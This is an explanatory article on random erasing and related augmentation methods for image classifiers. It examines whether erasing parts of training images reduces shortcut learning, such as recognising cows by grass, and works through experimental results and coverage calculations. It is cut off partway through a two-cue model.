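# Random erasing and shortcut learning in neural networks

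## Shortcuts, intrinsic features and the claim made for random erasing

Random erasing is a way of training neural networks to recognise images. Each time a training image is used, a program may overwrite a randomly placed rectangle in it with noise or a single colour. The label stays the same, so the network has to reach the same answer from what remains visible.

The technique is a form of data augmentation, which means altering training examples (by rotating them, cropping them or adding noise) to get more variety without collecting new data. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives augmentation the further purpose of reducing the effect of misleading correlations in the original data. People who use random erasing often make a similar claim for it. They reason that if a different part of the picture is hidden each time, the network can no longer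 depend on one convenient clue and has to learn what the object looks like. This reasoning is plausible, but it combines several claims, and the evidence for them varies considerably.

### Cows on grass

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that seems to classify cows well but fails on a picture of a cow on a beach. Most of the cows in its training pictures stood on grass, and the network had learned to detect the grass. A network may also make the opposite error and label a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

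Grass here is a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the network. The outline of the body, the muzzle and the horns are intrinsic features, which belong to the animal and still predict "cow" when the surroundings change. (Geirhos and colleagues call these "intended features", and many later papers use "core features".) The distinction depends on what the network is for, not on anything in the pixels. For a network built to detect pasture, grass would be an intrinsic feature and the cow's outline a shortcut.

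The usual test, called in-distribution testing, does not expose the problem. Researchers split one collection of pictures at random, train on one part and test on the other. A network that identifies cows by detecting grass passes this test, because the test cows stand on grass too. Out-of-distribution testing uses pictures from a different source, or pictures in which someone has deliberately broken the link between cue and label. Geirhos and colleagues show the difference with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network easily classified new pictures of the same kind, but did no better than chance once position no longer indicated the label, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

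Ordinary training produces such a network because it minimises the average error over the training set, and a right answer counts the same whether it comes from the muzzle or from the grass. An invented training set has 1,000 cows, 950 on grass and 50 on sand, and 1,000 camels, 950 on sand and 50 on grass. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" gets 100 of the 2,000 pictures wrong, an average error of 5%, but its error on cows standing on sand is 100%. Ye and colleagues treat the average error over all groups of pictures and the maximum error over the groups as separate objectives, and ordinary training minimises only the average. A rule based on the animals' shape could bring the average error to zero, but that is only five percentage points lower than with the background rule. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, the background rule would already have zero error on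 the training set, so learning the shape rule would not reduce it.

The shortcut also tends to be easier to learn. A cow's outline changes with its pose, its distance and the camera angle, while the green behind it changes little. Ye and colleagues use the term "simplicity bias" for the tendency of deep networks to learn the less complex pattern, such as a background, even where a more complex one predicts the label equally well. According to Geirhos and colleagues, the most common loss function for classification adds to the problem because it encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor. More data helps if the new pictures break the correlation, but not much if the whole collection shares the same bias, such as the similar backgrounds that *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) gives as an example.

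Shortcuts also affect medical imaging. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. The network had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could predict pneumonia reasonably well by combining this with how common the disease was at each hospital.

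### From occlusion to shortcuts

Zhong, Zheng and colleagues (2017) proposed random erasing in *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* to reduce overfitting and make networks more robust to occlusion, the partial hiding of an object, as when a cow stands behind a fence. They tested robustness to occlusion directly by covering half of each test picture in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with random pixels. The network trained with random erasing got 56.36% of the pictures wrong, against 75.04% for the network trained without it. The paper does not discuss shortcuts. It mentions the background when comparing random erasing with random cropping, but Zhong and colleagues write that cropping reduces the background's part in the network's decision, while erasing keeps the overall structure of the object.

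The claim that random erasing reduces overfitting does not imply that it prevents shortcut learning. An overfitted network has fitted peculiarities of its training pictures and does badly on new pictures from the same source, whereas a network that has learned a shortcut does well on them. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the two for this reason. A method can therefore substantially reduce overfitting and raise the usual test score while the network still relies on a shortcut, such as detecting grass.

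DeVries and Taylor used stronger language in the same year. Their paper, *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017), introduced a version of random erasing that blanks a square of fixed size, and said that it "forces models to take more of the full image context into consideration". Their main motive was again occlusion, and they wanted to prevent networks from depending on a few key visual features. Their pictures suggest what those features were. An early version of Cutout removed the regions to which the network responded most strongly, and it often hid heads, legs or wheels. Heads and wheels are intrinsic features in the terms used above. Erasing may well help a network that recognises cows only by their heads, but recognising cows by the grass is a different weakness, and the "full image context" includes the grass.

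DeVries and Taylor trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with and without Cutout and compared the strength of its activations, the outputs of its internal feature detectors. With Cutout, the early layers were more active overall, and the deeper layers had more activations in the tail of the distribution. They took the change in the deeper layers to mean that the network was using a wider variety of features. That is a reasonable guess, but the strength of an activation does not show what the detector responds to, and a detector for lawns would count just as much as a detector for hooves.

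Later authors repeated the claim more often than they tested it. *SSA* (2021), a paper on locating objects in images, describes erasing methods as forcing the classifier to recognise objects through other areas of the picture. *DALib*, a review of augmentation software, says that removing regions makes a model attend to the entire object and not only to its most telling parts. *Spatiotemporal Feature Learning for Daily-Life Cough Detection Using FMCW Radar* (October 2025) applies erasing to maps of radar signals and states that it "prevents the model from over-relying on specific regions". These sentences introduce a technique and report no measurement of what the network relies on. Some authors were more careful. The survey *Data Augmentation in Classification and Segmentation* discusses only occlusion and overfitting, and warns that a random rectangle may remove the object altogether, which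 makes the method a poor choice for reading licence plates.

When applied papers offer evidence, it is often accuracy. Deng, Liu and Xiao (2022), in *Deep-Learning-Based Wireless Visual Sensor System for Shiitake Mushroom Sorting*, wrote that erasing "could force" a network to learn a broader range of features. Their final model, trained with erasing and two other regularising methods, reached 99.2% accuracy, and the finished system sorted 204 mushrooms with 98.53% accuracy. They trained the model on four fifths of a set of 903 photographs and validated it on the rest. That is in-distribution testing, so one would expect a high score whether or not the model used a shortcut.

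Other papers use heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that contributed most to the network's answer. *Interpretable Multi-Label Classification for Tibiofibula Fracture 2D CT Images with Selective Attention*, from December 2024, shows a scan that a network classified correctly although its heat map missed the fractures. After training with erasing, the heat map was more concentrated on the fractures. However, the erasing was only partly random. In images with several fractures, the program blanked a box that someone had already drawn around one of them, so the method relied on information about where the intrinsic features were, which random erasing does not use.

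*A Lightweight Automatic Wildlife Recognition Model Design Method Mitigating Shortcut Learning* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing the claim about shortcuts. Its first author is Yujie Zhong, not the Zhun Zhong of Random Erasing. The researchers used camera-trap pictures of six species from a nature reserve in Inner Mongolia. Camera traps stay in one place, so a species tends to appear against the same few backgrounds. The researchers measured how much of the model's heat map fell inside a box drawn around the animal. Cutout raised that share above the baseline, but accuracy fell slightly below it. They concluded that Cutout loosens the tie between animal and background "to some extent".

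They attribute the lower score to animal features lost under the blank squares. But the score could also have fallen because the network learned to rely less on the background, which would be a sign of success. The test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, where the background does help to predict the species, so a network that uses it less has less information to work with. Testing on pictures from new sites could have distinguished between the two explanations. The heat maps are not conclusive either, since *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) notes that maps of this kind can fail basic sanity checks and can change under small perturbations of the input.

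*MiMu* (2025) describes a method for reducing reliance on several shortcuts at once. One component, similar to random erasing, masks randomly chosen attention positions inside a transformer, a type of network that weighs different parts of the image against one another. The tests are suitable for checking reliance on shortcuts because they put objects on backgrounds from random classes and overlay watermarks that belong to the wrong class. But masking attention differs from blanking pixels, and results for the whole method do not establish the effect of random erasing alone.

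### Three statements in one claim

The claim that random erasing makes networks learn intrinsic features in place of shortcuts contains three statements:

1. The network learns more features than it would have learned without erasing.
2. It relies less on the shortcut, so that the grass carries less weight in its answers.
3. It does better on out-of-distribution data.

Each needs its own evidence, because each can be true while the next is false.

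Even if random erasing makes a network learn more features, some of them may be shortcuts themselves, such as a fence or a water trough. Others may be features of the cow, yet the network may still rely on the grass. When the erased rectangle covers the cow's head, most of the grass remains visible and predicts the label just as well as before. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) argues that robustness comes from keeping low-level cues, such as colour and texture, from becoming too reliable early in learning, rather than from degrading what the network sees. Random erasing degrades the picture, but whether it makes a shortcut less reliable depends partly on how much of the picture the shortcut occupies.

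Some evidence from inside networks also suggests that learning a shortcut and losing an intrinsic feature are separate processes. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) divides shortcut learning into these two parts. It found that earlier layers typically did more to encode the shortcut, while later layers did more to forget the intrinsic feature. The dataset and the network's architecture had the most effect on the encoding, whereas the choice of optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the network during training, was among the factors that affected the forgetting. A training method could therefore preserve the muzzle and the horns without reducing the network's reliance on the grass.

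Even if the network gives less weight to grass, its performance on new data may not improve. One reason is that another shortcut can take over. *MiMu* assumes that a model relies strongly on some shortcuts and weakly on others, and a network that relies less on grass may rely more on the ear tags that one farm puts on its cows. The network may also have lost some detail about the animal through erasing, as the wildlife group suspected. Or the new pictures may differ in some way unrelated to the shortcut, such as being taken with a worse camera. And if the new cows also stand on grass, a network that ignores grass lacks a cue that would have helped.

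A better score on new data also doesn't prove that the network gives the shortcut less weight. For example, a network might score "cow" by adding three points for grass, subtracting three for sand and adding one for a cow's head. A cow on a beach gets minus two, and the network answers "camel". After training with erasing, the network also adds two points for the legs and one for the coat, so the same cow gets plus one and the answer is right. Yet swapping grass for sand still changes the score by six points. One could call this less reliance, since the answer no longer flips, or the same reliance outweighed by better evidence. Accuracy on beach cows alone cannot distinguish this network from one that has stopped using the background. Telling them apart requires changing the background behind the same cow and measuring how much the score changes.

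## How to erase, and what it gains on familiar data

How much erasing can weaken a shortcut such as grass depends on how much of the image it hides, where, and how often. Random Erasing, the 2017 method of Zhong and colleagues, controls this with five parameters: the probability p of erasing part of an image, the smallest and largest share of the image to erase, and the lowest and highest aspect ratio (height divided by width) of the erased box. The usual settings for image classification are p = 0.5, an area between 2% and 40% of the image, and an aspect ratio between 0.3 and 3.33 (1/0.3).

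### One picture, step by step

Each time the program loads a training image of width W, height H and area S = W × H, it does the following:

1. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is p or more, the image stays as it is.
2. Otherwise it draws an area S_e between 2% and 40% of S, and an aspect ratio r_e between 0.3 and 3.33.
3. It computes the height and width of the box: H_e = √(S_e × r_e) and W_e = √(S_e / r_e). Multiplied together, these give S_e, and the height divided by the width gives r_e.
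4. It picks a random point (x_e, y_e) in the image as the box's top left corner.
5. If x_e + W_e ≤ W and y_e + H_e ≤ H, the box fits inside the image and the program keeps it. If not, the program returns to step 2 and draws everything again.
6. It overwrites each pixel in the box with random values between 0 and 255.

A photograph of a cow that is 224 pixels wide and 224 high has 50,176 pixels. Suppose the program selects it for erasing and draws an area of 20% and an aspect ratio of 0.5. The box then has an area of 10,035 pixels, a height of √(10,035 × 0.5) ≈ 71 and a width of √(10,035 / 0.5) ≈ 142. If its top-left corner lands 100 pixels from the left and 60 from the top, its right edge would be at 242, outside the picture, so the program draws again. This time it gets an area of 10% and an aspect ratio of 1.5, which give a box 87 pixels high and 58 wide. With its corner at 120 across and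 90 down, the box ends at 178 across and 177 down, so it fits. The program fills it with noise, perhaps covering the cow's shoulder, and keeps the label "cow". On the next pass through the training set, it may leave the same photograph alone or cover a patch of sky.

The retry in step 5 makes very large boxes much rarer than the range "2% to 40%" suggests, because large boxes fail the test more often. A square that covers 2% of the image has sides 14% as long as the image's and fits at about 74% of the possible corner points. A square that covers 40% fits at only about 14% of them. Tall boxes are also more common than wide ones in the first draw, since about 77% of the aspect-ratio range from 0.3 to 3.33 lies above 1.

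Many people use the version in timm, an open-source library of image models, which differs in both respects. It places the box only where it fits, and it draws the logarithm of the aspect ratio, so tall and wide boxes are equally likely. By default, the box covers at most a third of the image and is filled with a constant, though noise is an option. The boxes may therefore differ in shape and contents between two papers that both report "Random Erasing".

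### The reasons for each choice

Zhong and colleagues varied the settings one at a time on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer network. Every setting they tried did better than training without erasing. The error averaged 4.48% with p and the maximum area each between 0.2 and 0.8, compared with 5.17% without erasing and 4.31% at the usual settings. They compared the settings by their error on the test pictures, so the 4.31% is probably slightly too low, and 4.48% is the safer estimate of the error a user would get.

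According to DeVries and Taylor, the size of the erased region matters more than its shape. They tuned Cutout on a held-out tenth of the training images. As the square grew, accuracy rose and then fell, eventually below that of a network trained without Cutout. The best square was 16 × 16 pixels on CIFAR-10, a quarter of each 32 × 32 image, and 8 × 8 on CIFAR-100, a sixteenth. CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes, and they reason that telling a maple from an oak depends more on small details than on context. The best size for accuracy therefore depends on how alike the classes are, and it may not be the size that would hide a particular shortcut.

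Erasing only half the images leaves the network some examples in which most of the picture is visible, and DeVries and Taylor think it needs them. They apply Cutout to every image but let the square extend past the border, so that it sometimes hides very little. They found this critical to good performance. Keeping the square inside the image worked about as well only when they applied it half the time.

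Zhong and colleagues also compared four ways to fill the erased box. Random noise gave an error of 4.31%, the average colour of ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) 4.35%, black 4.62% and white 4.85%. All four errors were lower than the 5.17% of the network trained without erasing, but noise and the average colour beat black and white by more than the variation between runs.

*Hide-and-Seek* (Singh and Lee, 2017), which hides several patches of an image at once, gives a likely reason. The first layer of an image network applies small filters, each computing a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it. Some filters lie over a hidden patch during training, but none do when the trained network is used. If the fill shifts the typical size of these sums, the later layers learn from values that they will not receive in use. Singh and Lee therefore fill the patches with the mean colour μ of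 the training set. A filter with weights w then gives Σ w·μ over a hidden patch, which is also its average output over visible ones.

For example, if a filter's weights add up to 2 and grey pixels average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the filter's average output over ordinary pictures is 1. Its output is also 1 over a mean-grey patch, but 0 over a black patch and 2 over a white one. Random values from 0 to 255 average 127.5, close to the ImageNet means of 125, 122 and 114 for red, green and blue, which would explain why noise does as well as the mean colour. This argument covers only averages, and a flat grey patch still lacks the variation found in part of a real picture.

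Filling with zeros can produce different colours. In the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, zero means black. Cutout also fills its squares with zeros, but DeVries and Taylor recommend first shifting the pixel values so that their mean is zero, which makes zero the mean colour. Zero is also the mean colour for the default fill in timm, which expects images that the user has already normalised.

Image classification data don't mark where the object is, so the erased box can fall anywhere in the picture. Data for object detection, the task of finding and naming every object in an image, include a box around each object, so Zhong and colleagues could compare erasing anywhere in the image with erasing only inside those boxes. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard detection dataset, and measured mean average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many false alarms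 it raises. The score was 69.1% without erasing, 70.5% with erasing anywhere in the image, 71.0% with erasing only inside the objects' boxes, and 71.5% with both. With a larger training set, the scores were 74.8%, 75.6%, 75.8% and 76.2%.

Using the object boxes thus gained little over erasing anywhere. Erasing inside the cow's box also does nothing to make the grass a less useful shortcut, because it removes mostly cow and leaves the surrounding pasture untouched.

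### Why the region has to move

A program could always blank the middle of the picture instead of drawing a new box each time. Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) tried something close to this in *Context Encoders*. They trained a network to fill in a missing part of a photograph from its surroundings, hoping it would learn features useful for other tasks. When the missing part was always the central square, the network filled it in quite well, but it learned low-level features tied to the boundary of the mask, which are of little use for pictures without a mask.

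They then tried two kinds of random mask. One was several smaller blocks, possibly overlapping, that covered up to a quarter of the image. The blocks still had sharp edges that a filter could detect, so the other kind used irregular shapes, taken from the outlines of objects in a different dataset. Both worked about equally well and produced much more general features than the central square. Moving the mask seems to have mattered more than removing its straight edges.

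The task was filling in missing parts of images, so the result may not fully carry over to classification. Knowing exactly where the hole begins helps a network fill it in, but it doesn't help a classifier, because the edge of a randomly placed box gives no information about whether the picture shows a cow. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2018) make this argument in a longer version of *Hide-and-Seek*. They found no noticeable traces of the patches in the first-layer filters of a network trained on ImageNet with moving patches.

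For a classifier, the box should move for a simpler reason. If it always covered the same place, the network would never train on what was there and could rely on a cue elsewhere that was always visible. With p = 0.5 and the 300 passes through the data that Zhong and colleagues used, each picture appears with a hole about 150 times, nearly always in a different place, so every region is visible in some passes and hidden in others.

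### What the variants remove and put back

Random Erasing has several close relatives, which differ in the region they remove and in its replacement.

| Method | What it removes | What it puts back |
|---|---|---|
| Random Erasing | One box of random size and shape, inside the image, in about half the images | Random noise or the mean colour |
| Cutout | One square of fixed size in every image, sometimes partly over the border | Zeros, meaning the mean colour after normalisation |
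| Hide-and-Seek | Each cell of a grid, usually with probability 0.5 | The mean colour of the training set |
| GridMask | Evenly spaced squares, with random spacing and offset | Zeros after normalisation |
| DropBlock | Blocks of a feature map inside the network | Zeros |
| CutMix | One box of random size | The same area of another training image, with a mixed label |

Hide-and-Seek divides a 224 × 224 picture into, say, 16 cells of 56 × 56 pixels and hides or keeps each cell independently. It can cover a dog's head and hind legs while leaving the body visible, which a single box cannot do.

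GridMask addresses a different weakness of the single box. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020) point out in *GridMask Data Augmentation* that one box may cover the whole object, which leaves nothing to learn from, or miss it entirely, which leaves the picture as easy as before. GridMask instead erases squares spaced on a regular grid. If r is the fraction of each grid unit's side that stays visible, the share of the image that survives is 1 − (1 − r)², or 84% at the r = 0.6 they chose for ImageNet. They simulated 100,000 images and counted a failure whenever a method hid or spared at least 99% of the object. GridMask failed less often than Cutout or Hide-and-Seek at every size of square. But this definition of failure considers only the object. If a shortcut is in the background, the best outcome would be to hide it completely and leave the object visible, and a regular grid is unlikely to do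 that when the shortcut is larger than one of its squares.

*DropBlock* (2018) describes a method that drops blocks of values from feature maps, the grids of numbers inside the network that record where in the picture each internal detector has responded. It is related to dropout, an older technique that sets randomly chosen values in the network to zero during training, and with a block size of one the two are much the same. Dropping at a fixed rate did not work well, so one version of DropBlock changes the rate during training. Erasing pixels is more thorough in one respect because, as DeVries and Taylor point out, whatever is removed from the input is also missing from every later feature map. Dropping parts of separate maps may remove a feature from one and leave it in another.

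*CutMix* (Yun, Han and colleagues, 2019) addresses the complaint that blanked areas teach the network nothing. It fills the hole with the corresponding piece of a second training image and mixes the labels. For a W × H image, the method draws a number λ between 0 and 1, cuts a box of width W√(1 − λ) and height H√(1 − λ), and sets the label to λ times the first label plus (1 − λ) times the second. With λ = 0.75 and a 224 × 224 picture, the box measures 112 × 112 pixels, a quarter of the area. If the box brings a piece of a camel picture into a cow picture, the label becomes 75% cow and 25% camel.

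CutMix sets the label by the area of the pasted piece, even if the piece contains only background. *Survey* (Naveed, Anwar and colleagues, 2021), a review of methods that mix and delete parts of images, describes several later methods that try to correct this. If the piece from the camel picture contains only sand, the label is still 25% camel, so CutMix trains the network on the association between sand and camels that a user would want to weaken.

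Tests of altered versions of CutMix also provide some evidence about placement in classification. On CIFAR-100, CutMix reduced the network's error from 16.45% to 14.47%. When Yun and colleagues drew the boxes mostly near the centre of the image, most of that gain was lost and the error was 15.95%. Fixing the box size at 16 × 16 pixels raised the error less, to 14.97%.

### Gains on pictures from the same source

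In their main experiments, Zhong and colleagues compared networks that started from the same initial weights and differed only in whether training included Random Erasing. They trained all the networks with random crops and horizontal flips, and ran each comparison on small pictures five times. On CIFAR-10, Random Erasing reduced the error of an 18-layer pre-activation ResNet, a common type of image network, from 5.17% to 4.31%, or 86 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test pictures. The error of a wider and deeper network, WRN-28-10, fell from 3.80% to 3.08%. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's error fell from 24.50% to 24.03% and WRN-28-10's from 18.49% to 17.73%. Gains were similar on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing.

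In the 2020 version of their paper, Zhong and colleagues added results on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. With random erasing, the error of a 50-layer ResNet fell from 23.39% to 22.75%, and the errors of the 34-layer and 101-layer versions fell by 0.33 and 0.55 percentage points. These gains are modest, and much smaller relative to the remaining error than the gain on CIFAR-10. They also report improvements in person re-identification.

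Erasing works better as a supplement to other augmentations than as a replacement for them. Without any augmentation, the 18-layer network misclassified 11.31% of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Erasing alone reduced this to 10.13%, flipping alone to 8.30% and cropping alone to 6.33%. Cropping and flipping together reduced it to 5.17%, and adding erasing to both reduced it further to 4.31%.

Zhong and colleagues also tested whether removing pixels in any pattern would help. They applied dropout to single pixels of the input, and separately replaced scattered pixels with random values. Both raised the error at every strength they tried. Dropout at a rate of 0.1% raised it from 5.17% to 5.37%, and at 10% to 6.38%. With noise in 40% of the pixels, roughly as many as Random Erasing overwrites, the error was 6.52%. The benefit therefore comes from removing a connected region. Neighbouring pixels carry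 much the same information, as DeVries and Taylor explain, so a network can still see the cow's head through scattered gaps. Scattered noise also changes the fine texture of the whole picture, and the test pictures have no such noise. When Singh and Lee trained a network with half of the input values dropped at random, its filters adapted to the damaged pictures and it did very badly on whole ones.

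Other groups found gains of varying size. DeVries and Taylor report that Cutout reduced the CIFAR-10 error of their 18-layer network from 4.72% to 3.99%. On ImageNet, Yun and colleagues measured errors of 23.68% for a 50-layer ResNet without these methods, 22.93% with Cutout and 21.40% with CutMix. They report the best result reached during training, which makes every method in the comparison look better. On CIFAR-100, Cutout alone did not improve their much larger network, whose error was 16.53% with it and 16.45% without it.

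Chen and colleagues report the least favourable result for Random Erasing. In their CIFAR-10 table, it raises the accuracy of an 18-layer ResNet only from 95.28% to 95.32%, while Cutout reaches 96.25% and GridMask 96.54%. The gain on a Shake-Shake network is also 0.04 points. They copied the only large gain they list for it, on WRN-28-10, from the original paper. They were promoting a competing method and may have tuned Random Erasing less carefully, but a user should not count on the full improvement that Zhong and colleagues found.

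### Erasing in current training recipes

Erasing was still common in 2026, though far from universal. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim et al., 2026) lists eight training recipes from timm, five of which include Random Erasing. *TreemapMix* (2026), which adapts timm recipes for ImageNet, uses it in all but the one that turns off changes to single images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) applies erasing with a probability of only 0.1. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses 0.25, but leaves erasing out of adversarial training, which adds noise designed to fool the network, so that the two don't interfere. The October 2025 radar study of coughs applied erasing to signal maps rather than photographs.

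Other recent recipes leave out random erasing. *OA-CutMix* (2026), which corrects the labels of CutMix, lists crops, flips and a set of random image changes for networks trained from scratch. *Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) uses crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes, together with CutMix or a method that blends two whole images. Recipes that include erasing usually combine it with several such augmentations, so a good score for the finished model is little evidence of how much erasing contributed.

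### Accuracy and the features behind it

All these gains come from in-distribution tests, so they do not show whether the network learned the cow's legs or the fence behind it. Accuracy can even fall while a network gets better at locating objects. Singh and Lee trained a network on ImageNet with class labels only, then used its heat map to draw a box around the object. A box counted as correct if it overlapped enough with one drawn by a person. Hide-and-Seek with patches of 32 × 32 pixels raised the share of correct boxes from 54.90% to 58.75%, as one would expect if the network was using more of the object, but classification accuracy fell from 60.23% to 57.94%. Conversely, the ImageNet network that Yun and colleagues trained with Cutout classified better than the one trained without it, but scored slightly worse as the starting point for Faster R-CNN, a common object detector (75.0% against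 75.6%).

Singh and colleagues also show a case in which hiding patches led a network to rely more on an object's surroundings. In ImageNet, fences often appear next to houses. A network trained on whole pictures put its box around the fence, while one trained with Hide-and-Seek also included parts of the house. By their account, the house was still visible when patches covered parts of the fence during training, so the network began to use the house to recognise fences.

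## How to work out which shortcuts erasing can weaken

Erasing can weaken a shortcut only if the box hides it in some training views and leaves the network another cue to learn from in those views. A user can estimate both on paper before training, using only the shortcut's size and position and a rough idea of how reliably each cue predicts the label.

### Local and diffuse shortcuts

A local shortcut, such as a metal token on an X-ray, occupies a small part of the image. A diffuse shortcut, such as grass, colour or camera noise, spreads over most or all of it. In *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance*, Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2023) added one of each kind to CIFAR-10 pictures. For each of the 45 pairs of classes, they trained networks to tell the two classes apart. Their local shortcut was a horizontal line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class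 and blue for the other. Their diffuse shortcut was a faint mask of random noise over the whole picture, with a different fixed mask for each class. They meant the line to resemble a marker in the corner of a radiograph, and the mask slight distortions from a camera lens.

Only 30% of the training pictures carried the planted cue, so the networks had to recognise the rest without it. Networks trained in the ordinary way still learned both shortcuts. Their accuracy was very high on test pictures with the matching cue and low on pictures with the other class's cue. Dagaev and colleagues did not test erasing. Their remedy gives less weight to training pictures that a very small network classifies confidently. It worked for both shortcuts because it acts on whole pictures, so the cue's position doesn't matter.

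Position and size matter for erasing. A box that hides a fifth of the picture can cover the whole red line, but it always leaves four fifths of the noise mask visible. A simple calculation suggests that the network can still detect the mask almost as well. Suppose a detector adds up how well each pixel agrees with the mask, and the photograph underneath behaves like independent noise. The signal-to-noise ratio then grows with the square root of the number of visible pixels, so hiding 20% of them leaves √0.8, or 89%, of it. A detector that errs on 0.13% of whole pictures would err on 0.37% of pictures with a fifth hidden, and on 1% with two fifths hidden. Grass is probably even harder to hide, because a single visible patch is often enough for the network to detect it.

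Some diffuse shortcuts are invisible to people. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and JPEG compression leave in pixels. When they recompressed the ImageNet training pictures so that the compression settings strongly predicted the class, the networks did worse on the original test pictures. In a separate experiment on unaltered ImageNet pictures, combining colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey greatly reduced the networks' sensitivity to such traces. Each of these operations alters the whole image, whereas erasing alters only a box within it.

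A texture that covers the whole picture stays visible outside an erased box. The same is true of the patterns studied in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* by Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), who treated each picture as a sum of waves of different frequencies. They found that about 5% of the frequencies were enough to identify some ImageNet classes. Each wave runs across the whole picture, so a box interrupts only part of it. Wang and colleagues contrast these patterns with a visible source tag on a fifth of the horse pictures in the Pascal VOC dataset, which a box could hide. Diffuse cues may also exist in several copies. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports that, in texture datasets, removing the lowest frequencies from only the brightness or only the colour of the pictures did not eliminate the shortcut.

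The kind of shortcut a dataset contains is not always obvious. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) maps the image regions that contribute to a shortcut. On chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, many regions appeared to contribute, though the paper does not describe the shortcut as definitely diffuse. Someone who knows about the metal token could therefore miss other signs of the hospital elsewhere in the scan.

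Large cues, such as backgrounds, are easy for networks to learn as well as hard to erase. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) drew a circle and a square at random places in 224-pixel pictures, with colours that indicated the label. The square's colour was the intrinsic feature and matched the correct label 90% of the time. When the circle was as reliable as the square but larger, an 18-layer ResNet relied on it more than an optimal classifier would. When the circle was four times as large, this happened even if it was less reliable than the square.

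### How often a box covers a cue

The position of a local shortcut's cue matters as much as its size. The figures below are calculations, not experimental results. They assume a picture of 224×224 pixels, an erased square of 100×100 pixels (a fifth of the picture's area) and a cue of 20×20 pixels.

With Random Erasing, the square's left edge has 125 possible positions inside the picture, from 0 to 124. A cue in the exact centre occupies pixels 102 to 121. The square covers the cue's full width when its left edge lies between 22 and 102, which is 81 of the 125 positions. The same holds vertically, so the square hides the whole cue in (81/125)² = 42% of draws, or 21% of training views at p = 0.5. The square covers a cue in the extreme corner only when it sits exactly in that corner, which happens in one draw out of 15,625.

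Cutout can centre its square on any of the 224 × 224 pixels. The square covers the central cue from 81 of the 224 positions in each direction, which is (81/224)², or about 13%, of all placements. For the corner cue, the figure is 51 positions in each direction, which is (51/224)², or about 5%. Cutout is applied to every picture, so these are also the shares of views in which it covers each cue.

| Position of the cue | Square inside the picture, share of draws | Square inside the picture, share of views at p = 0.5 | Cutout, share of views |
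|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 42% | 21% | 13% |
| 10 pixels from both edges | 0.8% | 0.4% | 7% |
| Extreme corner | 0.006% | 0.003% | 5% |

Cutout does better in the corner because its square can extend past the border. It then hides between 5% and 20% of the picture.

The subject of a photograph is usually near the middle, while tags, dates and logos tend to be at the edges, so both methods hide a small central part of the object more often than a corner tag. The difference is extreme for boxes that must stay inside the picture. A square of this kind touches the corner tag at all in only 2.6% of draws, so if each view has a 50% chance of erasing (p = 0.5), the tag is complete in almost 99% of views. The network therefore trains on many images of cows with covered muzzles, but very few in which the tag is covered.

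Changing the size of the box does not solve this. A 50-pixel square, 5% of the picture, covers the central cue in 3% of draws. A 140-pixel square, close to the usual maximum of 40% of the picture, covers it in every draw because the square is too large to fit anywhere without covering the centre. Neither square covers the extreme corner more than about once in 7,000 draws. The size of the cue also matters. If the central cue is a logo with sides of 80 pixels, the 100-pixel square hides all of it in only 3% of draws, and it can never hide all of a logo wider than 100 pixels.

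Ordinary random cropping may work better than erasing against a tag at the very edge of the picture. The usual crop for CIFAR pictures adds a four-pixel border on each side and then cuts out a random 32 × 32 piece. By the same kind of calculation, this completely removes a three-pixel line in the top left corner in 57% of draws, while a 16-pixel Cutout square, the size DeVries and Taylor chose for CIFAR-10, hides it in 8%. When cropping doesn't remove the cue, it moves it, and *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (2022) found that shifting a planted shortcut made it harder to learn. If the tag were several pixels further in, a crop this small would only move it.

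### A model with two cues

Coverage gives the number of views without the shortcut, but not how the network responds to them. A model with two cues is small enough to solve exactly, and the result, like the coverage figures, is a calculation.

Suppose cows and camels are equally common. The background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the label in 95% of images. The animal's shape matches it in 85%, perhaps because many animals are far away. The two cues are independent given the label, so among cows, the background gives no information about whether the shape cue is right. Let s be +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and let c be +1 for a cow-like shape and −1 for a camel-like one. Erasing a cue sets it to 0.

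A logistic model computes the score w_s × s + w_c × c and converts it into a probability of "cow", 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Training adjusts the weights w_s and w_c to minimize the average log loss. The log loss for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct label. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

The true probabilities follow from Bayes' rule. Grass multiplies the odds of "cow" by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and a cow-like shape multiplies them by 0.85/0.15 = 5.67. Because the cues are independent given the label, the two factors simply multiply, and their logarithms add. The best weights are therefore:

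- w_s = log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the background
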